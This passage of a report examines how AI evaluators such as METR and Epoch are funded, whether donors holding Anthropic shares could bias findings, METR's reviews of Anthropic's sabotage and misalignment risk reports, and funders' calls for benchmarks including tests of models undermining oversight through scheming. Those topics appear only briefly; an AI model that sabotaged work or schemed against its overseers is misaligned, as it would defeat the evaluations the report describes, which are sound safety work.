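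He advised METR without pay and had no formal power over its findings. He would have had more influence over funding, because Open Philanthropy decided which organisations could hire and grow.

### The money still to come

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion from the public offering and $26 billion in a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Its market value was $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, according to Huamani's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Shareholders who had been rich only on paper could now expect to turn shares into cash, and many of them had promised to give much of it away.

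Anthropic's seven founders, including both Amodeis, have each pledged 80% of their shares to charity. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued their combined holdings at $99.3 billion and the pledges at $79.4 billion, using the latest private share price. At the market value reached in November, the pledged shares would be worth well over $100 billion. The average pledge in Sataua's calculation, about $11 billion, is more than the roughly $7 billion that Coefficient has given away in its history.

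In its filing for the share offering, Anthropic called the pledges voluntary and revocable, and left the timing and recipients open. The founders could give through charities, foundations or donor-advised funds. They can also give away almost all their shares without losing control, because a special share gives them joint control of 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Each founder keeps a part in that vote as long as he or she retains 2% of the ordinary shares he or she held at the time of the offering. A founder could therefore become one of the field's largest donors while still helping to run a company that the field evaluates.

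Anthropic also plans a Public Benefit Fund holding 5% of its shares. According to Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, the fund would be a company wholly owned by Anthropic and could give to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. Anthropic has suggested that the fund could address the effects of AI on workers, and says that much of its safety research will continue inside the company. The fund may never pay an evaluator, but if it did, the money would be Anthropic's own.

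Employees are a more likely source. Anthropic matched early employees' donations three to one, so an employee who gave shares worth $1 million could direct $4 million in all. The company told Olson that about half of its staff take part in donation matching. In February 2026, Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Transformer, a news publication about AI, discloses in the article that Coefficient is its main funder.

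OpenAI's charitable money is concentrated in the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the company, a stake that Olson valued at about $130 billion, and can appoint the company's board. A donor with a small stake in Anthropic, such as Good Ventures, has little say in what the company does, but an evaluator paid by the OpenAI Foundation would be taking money from the body that controls OpenAI.

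Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the two companies' share listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give away $37 billion. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, rounded this to about $40 billion in his interview with Smith and compared it to four or five Gates Foundations. That amount would still be less than a tenth of all American giving.

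Even a small part of this money could change who pays for AI safety. The main philanthropic funders gave the field roughly $550 million in 2025. If the new donors gave AI safety 1.5% of $37 billion, they would match that amount, and about half of the field's philanthropic money would come from people or institutions made rich by the two companies.

The forecast may be far too high. It assumes that OpenAI lists its shares too, that prices hold up and that donors give quickly. David Callahan, founder of the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little in the early years, partly because they are busy. Much of the money may go to malaria charities or political campaigns. Berger said Coefficient has "basically no idea" how much to expect, because Anthropic's donors are separate individuals. But KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable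 Windfall* reported three days after the listing that recipients were already making plans.

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, whose development Karnofsky led, recommends that developers have independent bodies review their safety claims and requires that those bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. In a post quoted by Transformer, Karnofsky noted that many Anthropic employees are socially part of the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" to nonprofits that might act as reviewers.

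His remark points to a problem with the rule. A nonprofit funded by Anthropic employees could own no shares in the company and have no contract with it, satisfying a narrow reading of "no financial interest", but its donors would still have less to give if the share price fell. METR refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, but it accepts money from Longview's pooled funds, and Transformer expects Longview to be one of the organisations that receive Anthropic employees' donations. Pooling makes it harder to tell whose money an evaluator is getting.

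### How a bad report could cost the evaluator money

The case for worrying about donors' shares rests on a chain of five steps:

1. A donor owns shares in a developer.
2. An evaluator publishes a critical report, and the share price falls.
3. The donor becomes poorer and has less to give.
4. The evaluator depends on the donor, so its own income falls.
5. The evaluator's managers foresee this and soften the report.

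The second step is far from certain. A 5% fall from $1.75 trillion would be a loss of $87.5 billion, which is a large loss for one technical report to cause. An evaluator could have an effect of that size if its findings led a government to block a release or a large customer to leave, but most reports have no such consequences. Before the listing, Anthropic's shares also had no daily market price that a report could move.

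Suppose, though, that the price does fall. How much would the evaluator lose? If a foundation cuts all its grants in proportion to its losses, the answer is

L = B × f × w × d

where B is the evaluator's annual budget, f is the share of the budget that the foundation provides, w is the share of the foundation's assets invested in the developer, and d is the fall in the developer's share price.

Take a foundation with $10 billion, 40% of it in one developer. A bad report cuts that developer's share price by 5%. The foundation's $4 billion holding loses $200 million, or 2% of its total assets. An evaluator with a budget of $20 million, all of it from the foundation, then loses 2% of its income:

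L = $20 million × 1 × 0.4 × 0.05 = $400,000

If a fall in the developer's share price reduced an evaluator's funding by $400,000, the evaluator would lose 2% of its budget, which might pay for one or two researchers. It would notice the loss but could easily survive it, and avoiding the loss would be a poor reason to risk its reputation by hiding a serious finding. If the share price never recovered, the evaluator would lose the same amount each year. If the developer's shares lost half their value, the evaluator would lose $4 million, a fifth of its income.

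The same formula can be applied to Bass's claim. Suppose that half of Good Ventures' assets really are Anthropic shares and that a report lowers the share price by 5%. Good Ventures' assets would then fall by 2.5%. If Epoch relied on Good Ventures for another grant the size of its latest, $22.7 million, and that grant shrank in proportion, Epoch would lose about $570,000. If METR had received $10 million from Coefficient through RAND and hoped for the same again, it would lose $250,000. Neither figure supports the idea that these organisations cannot afford for Anthropic's growth to stop.

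The calculation leaves out the funder's freedom to choose which grants to cut. Instead of cutting every grant by 2%, a foundation can renew the evaluator's grant in full, reduce it or end it. If the foundation ended the grant, an evaluator with no other donors would lose the whole $20 million, fifty times its loss from a proportional cut. If the report raises the chance of non-renewal by p, the expected loss from non-renewal is p × $20 million, which exceeds $400,000 when p is greater than 2 percentage points. The evaluator would therefore expect to lose more from a 3-percentage-point rise in the chance of non-renewal than from a certain 5% fall in the share price.

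The funder also has much more at stake in the share price than the evaluator does. In the example, the funder loses $200 million, ten times the evaluator's annual budget. A funder that cared only about its assets would be willing to pay more than that whole budget to stop the report from appearing. The evaluator's small, indirect stake gives it little reason to protect the developer, but the foundation's large, direct stake could give it a reason to prefer evaluators that do.

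Such a preference would be very hard to detect. The funder could act on it without threatening anyone, by supporting evaluators whose approach it found constructive. Those it turned down would see only a rejection, which could always have other explanations. Transformer reported that Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. The refusal alone is equally consistent with that motive and with a belief that the campaign would fail.

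A foundation that owns no shares but has strong opinions about AI policy could also drop an evaluator whose findings it disliked. Owning shares adds a financial motive, but the funder's power comes from concentrated funding, which is why f matters so much. An evaluator that gets a tenth of its budget from a shareholder can lose only that tenth if the shareholder stops funding it.

### Would donors want lenient reports or alarming ones?

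The interests of donors who own Anthropic shares depend on which company is being tested. The usual worry is that they want evaluators to be easy on Anthropic, but a damaging report about OpenAI could also make them richer by sending customers to Anthropic. Evaluators who wanted to please these donors would then be lenient with Anthropic and harsh with its rivals, and one could look for this pattern in their published findings.

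Bass predicted nearly the opposite. In his account, warnings about dangerous AI make Anthropic's models look powerful and build support for rules that would favour the company. Money from Anthropic's success then funds more warnings. Evaluators would therefore have a financial reason to exaggerate the danger of AI, even of Anthropic's own models.

Either claim could be true in some circumstances, but together they can explain any result. Critics can say that an evaluator is protecting the company when it finds little risk and generating hype when it finds a great deal. METR's published criticism of Anthropic is evidence against the simple version of the first claim, that evaluators shield the company. Bass could easily reconcile that criticism with his view, but only because he has not said what an honest evaluator would have published instead.

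### Does it help that the shares are meant for charity?

Defenders of these donors point out that the donors won't spend most of the gains on themselves. If Moskovitz and Tuna have put their stake in Anthropic into a charity, they can't take the money back when the price rises, which removes personal enrichment, the most obvious motive for protecting the company.

A charity that holds shares still has a motive of its own, because its leaders may want a high share price for entirely generous reasons, such as funding more vaccines and more safety research. Pledged shares are an even weaker safeguard. The Anthropic founders own theirs until they give them away, and even if they fulfill their pledges, the 20% they would keep was worth nearly $20 billion in total at the October price, or about $2.8 billion each.

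Tallinn has offered a different defence. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that companies like Anthropic would have raised the money without him. He also argues that AI shares rise in value when AI advances quickly, which is when safety work most needs funding, so they act as a hedge. This argument is reasonable, but it supports owning AI shares in general rather than shares in a company that one's grantees test. A donor could get much of the same protection by investing in chipmakers. Tallinn has acknowledged that it is fair to criticise people who worry about AI for investing in it.

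Donors' stated aims and history are also evidence. Tuna said in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that she and Moskovitz began to fund AI safety in 2015, years before Anthropic existed, so they can't have taken up the cause to protect shares in the company. She said one of Coefficient's three goals in this area is to make AI's dangers more visible, for example through evaluations of models' ability to help with cyberattacks or biological research. She added that companies have strong commercial reasons to make AI more capable and no comparable reasons to make it safe.

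A donor who believes this has a strong reason to want honest evaluations. In the example above, the report costs the foundation 2% of its assets. If the report also reveals a serious danger in time to prevent it, a foundation that exists to reduce such dangers should consider the money well spent. The donors' concern came before their shares, so it is unlikely to be merely a cover. That history is weaker evidence of how they would act when a finding is ambiguous and several billion dollars of future grants depend on the company. People in that position can sincerely persuade themselves that a harsh report is premature.

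Smith told Berger that some people see Coefficient as the "Anthropic Foundation", and Berger replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He said Coefficient lacks the personal stake that other players have in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it shares notes with the OpenAI Foundation, which hired one of his colleagues.

The source of most of the money supports Moskovitz's position, because his wealth came from Facebook and has paid for most of what Coefficient has given away. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires anyone who investigates grants to disclose relevant relationships and investments at least once a year. The legal team may then recommend an independent reviewer or recusal, and staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. But the public summary of the policy covers only team members, not what Coefficient's main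 donors own, so the rules could remove every conflict among the grantmakers without addressing the largest one, the donors' own investments.

Berger was also describing only the present, and Coefficient's donors are changing. In 2025 it directed more than $200 million from people other than Moskovitz and Tuna, according to Stanford PACS. Smith calls it a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new AI fortunes, along with the OpenAI Foundation. If that happens, Coefficient will have a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic's staff that is unrelated to the shares Moskovitz bought in 2021. An organisation that hopes to advise several hundred newly rich employees on their giving may hesitate to fund an evaluator that most of them consider unfair.

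## Has donor money changed what evaluators report?

Nobody has publicly documented a case in which a donor caused an AI evaluator to change, delay or withhold a finding. This is limited reassurance, because hardly anyone has looked. Researchers have traced who funds the evaluations in system cards, but that doesn't show whether the funding altered the results.

### What influence would look like

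An evaluator under pressure might soften the wording of a report between draft and publication, even though the data haven't changed. It might skip a test likely to embarrass the developer, or run the test and withhold the result. Over many evaluations, it might also judge companies in which its donors hold shares more favorably than other evaluators do.

Outsiders rarely see drafts, test plans or unpublished results, so they would usually need a leak to discover softened wording or a missing test. There may also be no written evidence to leak, because managers can guess what a donor would dislike without being told, and the person who chose "limited" over "inadequate" may not know why. Only a comparison of results across evaluators and companies could detect this kind of influence.

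### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Some of METR's donors, including Jaan Tallinn, invested in Anthropic. METR has also published more about Anthropic than any other evaluator has, so its record is the natural place to look for donor influence.

The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered a report on sabotage, the risk that a model acting on its own might contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave the reviewers both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so they could see what the public would not. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found the evidence in the earlier one generally clear.

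METR's next review, in May, was harsher (METR, 2026). METR criticized weaknesses in the staff survey behind Anthropic's February report and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests and other later evidence suggested that the model could not do the research by itself.

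METR then published two versions of this review, the original and one updated for changes Anthropic planned to make, and recommended that readers use the original. Readers can compare the two for signs that METR toned down its criticism.

Later in the year METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report under different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the text, though it did neither. The reviewers made small changes after hearing from Anthropic and state that none of their conclusions changed. Even an unused veto can affect a review, because the reviewers know about it while they write.

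### The November assessment

The second review accompanied METR's most ambitious study of a developer so far, which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

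Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

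METR also found that Anthropic had publicly understated how much AI was accelerating its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public and private versions of the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

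The public wording was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers a different impression than the private report would have. An outsider without access could not have found the discrepancy. This is the best example so far of METR using privileged access to correct a developer's public account.

Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR's full case to be stronger than the part it could publish. That may well be right, but readers can't confirm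 it without the redacted evidence.

METR's official statement was that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, saying the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. This difference is weak evidence that METR softened its official wording, because METR was judging the models of mid-July while Cotra was writing in November, and an organisation trying to protect Anthropic would be unlikely to let a prominent employee publish the blunter view.

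### What METR disclosed about itself

As in its other work, METR took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free, mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) uses the episode to criticise the disclosure standard METR followed. Evaluators use its checklist to state whether they currently work for the developer, so METR could accurately answer "No" while one of its evaluators was discussing a job there. METR disclosed the talks elsewhere in the same report, so the criticism applies more to the checklist than to METR's candour.

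The conflict was still serious. A job offer from the company under review could change one person's income far more than a donor's shares would. The incentive lasted for weeks, until the person turned down the offer. Review by a colleague is a good way to catch biased statements but is less good at catching omissions, because the colleague mainly sees what the conflicted person chose to write down.

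Bot Mutiny also says that Anthropic dropped a planned METR check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR was going to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR also warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

All of these pressures came from Anthropic, not from a donor. METR may have found it easier to notice and disclose pressure from the company it was working inside. But if an evaluator's staff fear losing something by criticising Anthropic, it is most likely their access.

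### What the critical reports can prove

METR published the May review and pointed out that the August report understated the acceleration. It would probably have done neither if donors with Anthropic shares could make it protect the company, so both are good evidence against crude bias. METR also does not appear to have lost funding because of them. According to its updates, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months before mid-August 2026. That period includes the May review, although some donors may have committed their money before reading it.

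The main finding of the November assessment is weaker evidence of METR's independence from its donors than it looks. Faster progress at Anthropic alarms people who worry about losing control of AI, but it may attract investors, and METR published the finding two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. A donor with Anthropic shares could have welcomed it. The criticism of Anthropic's reasoning and wording is stronger evidence, because it is hard to see how that would help the share price.

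Even a long list of published criticisms doesn't show that an evaluator reported everything it found. If it found ten problems and published six, readers would see the same six criticisms as if it had found only those six.

METR's reviews also have limits that METR itself set or accepted. The February report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic kept private, and METR states in its updated review that it did not examine whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. This was probably a decision about scope, but an evaluator that wanted to avoid a quarrel could make the same choice, and outsiders could not tell which reason applied.

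METR's funding is also unusually broad, so its independence says little about an evaluator that gets nine-tenths of its donations from one funder.

### Why access confuses the picture

Evaluators need the developer's permission for much of their work, whoever pays them. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside evaluations are usually ones a company has volunteered for or commissioned, and that the company controls the terms in both cases.

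If an evaluator funded by Anthropic shareholders were consistently milder about Anthropic than about OpenAI, readers could not tell why from the published reports alone. The donors' shares might be the reason, but the evaluator might also fear losing access to Anthropic, OpenAI might have let it see more that was worth criticising, or Anthropic's models might be safer.

Anthropic stopped METR's planned check on computing power, and outsiders know this only because METR said so. A critic who knew only that METR had planned the check and never completed it could have wrongly cited it as a clear example of an evaluator avoiding a subject that might hurt its donors.

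### Evidence from other fields

Medicine has the best measurements of how funding affects findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies funded in other ways. It reports the differences as risk ratios, where a ratio above 1 means that an outcome is more common in the sponsored studies.

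| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results showing that the product works | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 60% of independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76% of sponsored studies did. This estimate is based on 2,923 studies, and the estimate for overall conclusions is based on 4,583. Few of the papers covered harms, and the interval for harms is too wide to show whether sponsorship makes a difference.

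The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment). But a sponsor can get a favourable result and still pass these checks, for example by comparing its drug with a weak alternative. Conclusions also matched results less often in sponsored studies, so some of the favourable slant must have entered when the authors wrote up their findings. One way to look for donor influence on AI evaluations is therefore to compare the executive summary with the data.

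These comparisons use existing studies, whose sponsors were not assigned at random. Companies may mainly sponsor trials of products they already expect to work, which would raise the ratios even without bias. The figures are averages for medicine and can't serve as an estimate for AI.

There is similar evidence about academics. *Favourability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centres* (Almond, Du and Papp, 2022) used software to measure the tone of the centres' reports. Centres with fossil fuel funding wrote more favourably about natural gas than about renewable energy, while centres that depended less on such funding were more neutral about gas. Fossil fuel companies may have chosen to fund centres that already favoured gas.

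*Fifty Shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared 54 studies of quantitative easing, the large-scale purchase of bonds by central banks. Economists employed by central banks found larger effects on output and inflation than academics did, and used more positive language in their abstracts. Central bank economists who reported larger effects on output tended to have better careers afterwards. This pattern could arise without anyone ordering a result, because researchers can see who gets promoted.

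*Google Critic Ousted From Think Tank Funded by the Tech Giant* (Vogel, 2017) describes a dispute at the American think tank New America that is closer to the worry about AI evaluators and involves one of the same donors. New America had received more than $21 million from Google, from Eric Schmidt, who was then executive chairman of Google's parent company, and from his family's foundation. In June 2017 Barry Lynn, who ran New America's programme on monopolies, praised a European fine against Google. Schmidt told the think tank's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, that he was displeased, and within days she told Lynn that his team would have to leave. Slaughter denied that Google had influenced the decision and blamed Lynn's conduct towards colleagues.

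Outsiders can't know which account is right. Either way, a donor with an interest in a company complained about criticism of that company, and the critics then lost their place at their institution. There is no known comparable episode involving an AI evaluator. Schmidt also helped to run the company that Lynn had criticised in 2017, so his tie to it was much closer than a shareholder's.

### A shareholder is not a sponsor

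A drug company that sponsors a trial makes the product and profits directly if the trial succeeds. It often also designs the study, holds the data and influences what is published. A foundation that holds Anthropic shares has a financial interest too, but it normally does none of the testing and sees none of the confidential evidence.

A drug company that sponsors a trial can also change the trial itself. In AI evaluation, the donor pays, while the developer supplies the model, controls access and makes the redactions. A donor who wanted a more favorable report could influence it only through the evaluator's hope of another grant. Donors therefore probably affect findings less than drug sponsors do, though nobody has measured this. The medical figures are a better guide to the risk with evaluators that the developer pays directly, as Anthropic pays Accenture.

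### How to test for donor influence

Researchers could ask several evaluators with different donors to answer the same questions about the same version of a model, in the same period and with the same access and redaction rules. People who did not know which evaluator had written each report would then score how severe its conclusions were, say from 0 to 10.

Some evaluators are stricter than others with everybody, so each would also assess a rival's model. Suppose that evaluator A depends on donors who hold Anthropic shares, and that evaluator B's donors hold shares in neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. The measure of interest is

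D = (A's score for Anthropic − A's score for OpenAI) − (B's score for Anthropic − B's score for OpenAI)

If A scores Anthropic's model 4 and OpenAI's 6, while B scores them 5 and 6, then D = (4 − 6) − (5 − 6) = −1. Relative to OpenAI's model, A rated Anthropic's one point more favorably than B did. One pair of models is weak evidence because evaluators differ for many reasons, so the study would need to repeat the comparison with other pairs and average the results.

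The main difficulty is getting enough repetitions. If D typically varies by 2 points from one pair of models to the next, the researchers would need about 32 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true bias of 1 point at the usual level of statistical significance, or about 8 pairs for a bias of 2 points. Developers don't release major models fast enough for the larger study to finish soon, so a realistic version could detect strong favouritism but would probably miss subtle favouritism.

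The comparison would also need several evaluators on each side. With only A and B, any difference might come from something else about A, such as friendships at Anthropic.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a partial precedent for a study comparing evaluators with different donors. METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. The comparison would also need a second evaluator to do the same work. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, asks companies to admit several evaluation organisations and let them publish how their conclusions differ. If companies agreed to that and gave some of the evaluators the same questions, much of the study would already be in place.

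The evaluators Anthropic has announced so far would not make a good set for comparison. SecureBio covers biology, so it would answer different questions from METR. Accenture could answer the same questions, but comparing it with METR would test the effect of Anthropic's own money rather than donors' money. A government institute would be a better choice for evaluator B.

A cheaper version of this comparison would remove most of the problem of unequal access. Anthropic could give a second evaluator the confidential file that it gave METR for the August risk report, and the second evaluator could write its conclusions without consulting METR. Both would have judged the same evidence, so any difference in their conclusions could not come from what each had seen. The exercise would test only their judgement, and would miss any bias in which evidence METR had asked for.

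Evaluators could fill part of that gap by depositing their test plans and first drafts with a neutral party before the developer sees them. Researchers could later check which tests were removed, who removed them and how the wording changed. They would also need to know what the donors own. If Tallinn or Schmidt sold any stake he still holds in Anthropic and announced the date, researchers could compare what his grantees wrote about Anthropic before and after the sale.

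## Do funders decide which risks get tested?

Comparing evaluators' reports might reveal bias in the tests they ran, but it would not show which tests they never ran for lack of funding. A funder can influence which tests get run without seeing a draft or knowing what any test will find. Funders usually do this openly and give their reasons, so their influence over the choice of tests is much easier to document than influence over findings.

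### How a funder steers a field

The most visible way funders influence which risks get tested is a call for proposals, in which a funder lists the problems it wants solved and researchers propose projects that fit. Suppose a researcher thinks a study of content moderators' working conditions would be twice as valuable as a test of models' hacking ability. If the hacking test is three times as likely to win a grant, the researcher does better to propose it, and the other study goes unfunded without the funder ever rejecting it.

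Applicants often have to guess what a funder wants. In a 2025 call for proposals on testing AI, Open Philanthropy told applicants not to expect feedback on most first-round submissions. Without feedback, a funder's past grants are the best guide to its preferences, so new proposals tend to resemble those it has already funded.

Funders also help to create organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* describes a search, opened in September 2026, for people to found AI safety groups. Coefficient is using talent scouts and paying a bounty for successful referrals. Grants run from $200,000 for exploring an idea to more than $200 million for a large organisation. Founders may propose their own ideas, but Coefficient automatically filters out submissions that are not directly related to catastrophic risks from AI, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

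In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving says it particularly hopes to attract founders from the leading AI companies. These founders would know how developers build and test models. They might also share the developers' ideas about which dangers matter, and some would own stock in their former employers.

An evaluator's managers need the funder to renew its grants, so they have a reason to stay close to the work that won the first grant, even if the money came with no conditions. Coefficient has also reduced the number of people who decide, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This makes Coefficient much faster. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's planned AI safety institute 12 days after their first conversation. But two people's views can now settle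 whether a subject gets money from the field's largest funder.

### The calls for capability tests

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited researchers to build benchmarks for AI agents, and it made $25 million in grants. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for measuring what models can do. Open Philanthropy wanted to know how close agents were to doing consequential work in the real world. Under this call, it would not fund proposals to measure models' values, ethics or fairness, and it named two tests of social bias, StereoSet and BiasBench, as examples. It also excluded tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and trials of how AI affects people's work.

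Open Philanthropy's next call, in early 2025, focused more narrowly on catastrophe. Its starting point was that experts disagree about how quickly AI will advance. Governments and companies can still act through if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to do something, such as pause training, if its models cross a certain threshold of ability. These commitments depend on tests that can detect when a model crosses the threshold, and Open Philanthropy thought the existing tests were not good enough. It offered grants of typically $200,000 to $5 million for harder benchmarks, research on the science of evaluation, and ways to give outside evaluators better access to models.

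The benchmarks had to be directly relevant to global catastrophic risks, which Open Philanthropy defined as risks of harm on an enormous scale, such as a threat to billions of lives. It was most interested in four abilities:

- automating the work of top AI researchers
- adapting quickly to unfamiliar, hostile environments
- undermining human oversight, for example through scheming or persuasion
- carrying out cyberattacks

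Applicants could propose another ability if they described a specific catastrophe scenario that required it. Every benchmark had to test agents, and the hardest tasks were meant to take world-class experts days or longer, so that a high score would be strong evidence of danger.

These rules largely excluded benchmarks of bias, privacy or environmental harm. They also excluded tests of chatbots that only answer questions, however harmful the answers might be. The rest of the call was broader. Research on evaluation methods could test any ability, provided the methods might also work for dangerous ones, and better access to models would help evaluators of every kind.

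Open Philanthropy had outside help in writing the agenda. According to a footnote, the list of abilities came from the priorities of Holden Karnofsky, who had by then left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, and Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute commented on drafts. Open Philanthropy was already funding Apollo. Irving later left to start Resolution, an alignment research organisation, with $160 million from Coefficient, its largest AI safety grant so far. Consulting people who do the work improves a funder's call, but when grantees advise on it, it is hard to tell whether the funder or the evaluators set the agenda.

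### Which projects followed

Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* records a $3.39 million grant to a team led by Dawn Song, made in June 2025 under that year's call. Open Philanthropy had asked for tests covering the entire "kill chain", the sequence of steps that makes up a cyberattack, and the Berkeley team proposed to cover all of it. A project can therefore closely follow a funder's specification, though one grant can't show how Open Philanthropy spent the rest of the money.

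The grants that followed the 2023 call included $2,937,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended for a cybersecurity benchmark led by Percy Liang at Stanford. Good Ventures' *Center for Open Science — LLM Research Benchmark* lists another $1.7 million for measuring how well models can evaluate, replicate and conduct scientific research. Open Philanthropy also recommended $863,143 for a benchmark of AI research ability led by Arvind Narayanan at Princeton. Narayanan is a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI, so Open Philanthropy evidently did not require grantees to agree with its forecasts. Open Philanthropy said it wanted benchmarks on which a low score would make experts less worried.

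The British and American government institutes used two of the resulting tests to evaluate Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release: Cybench, from Liang's team, and LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark funded under the same call. A grant of less than $3 million therefore influenced what two governments measured. Open Philanthropy's original text also listed METR's tasks among these examples, but Coefficient Giving's current version omits them. METR lists no grant from Open Philanthropy, so the original was probably a mistake.

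### Restricted and unrestricted money at Epoch AI

Epoch AI's list includes grants earmarked for particular projects, such as Coefficient's for the data-centre tracker and Schmidt Sciences' for a mathematics test. These grants show what each funder wanted to fund, although Epoch may have suggested the projects itself. Most of Coefficient's money, however, has been general support.

But a funder can shape plans even without attaching conditions. In its September 2026 update, Coefficient took pride in having encouraged grantees to propose bigger plans, and gave Epoch as an example. It had recommended $68 million for Epoch over three years, more than double its support over the previous four. Epoch would roughly triple its capacity, expand its work on benchmarks and data, and add programmes on the economics of AI. The $22.7 million Epoch received in October is a third of that sum, so it is probably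 the first yearly instalment.

Even if Epoch may spend all $68 million freely, its managers knew when planning their work that Coefficient would decide whether to pay for it. Catherine Brewer, one of the two grantmakers who recommended the renewal, had also written most of the 2025 call. Brewer's judgement therefore affected both which new tests researchers proposed and how large the field's main source of public data would become. In Epoch's case the result was a wider agenda, since research on the economics of AI goes well beyond testing for catastrophe.

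### What evaluations leave out

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) measured how much developers and outsiders report about AI's effects on society. They examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, mostly by third parties. They scored each source on seven subjects, giving 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for results with enough detail to interpret them.

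Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers built the sample. They found third-party sources by searching for evaluations of each subject, so those sources would seldom score 0, but they counted developers' release reports even if the reports never mentioned the subject. Even without the comparison, the developers' scores are low, as the averages for three large companies show.

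| Subject | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.47 |
| Sensitive content | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.29 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| Environmental costs | 0.00 | 1.13 | 0.29 |
| Privacy | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.47 |
| Financial costs | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| **Average** | **0.51** | **1.30** | **0.74** |

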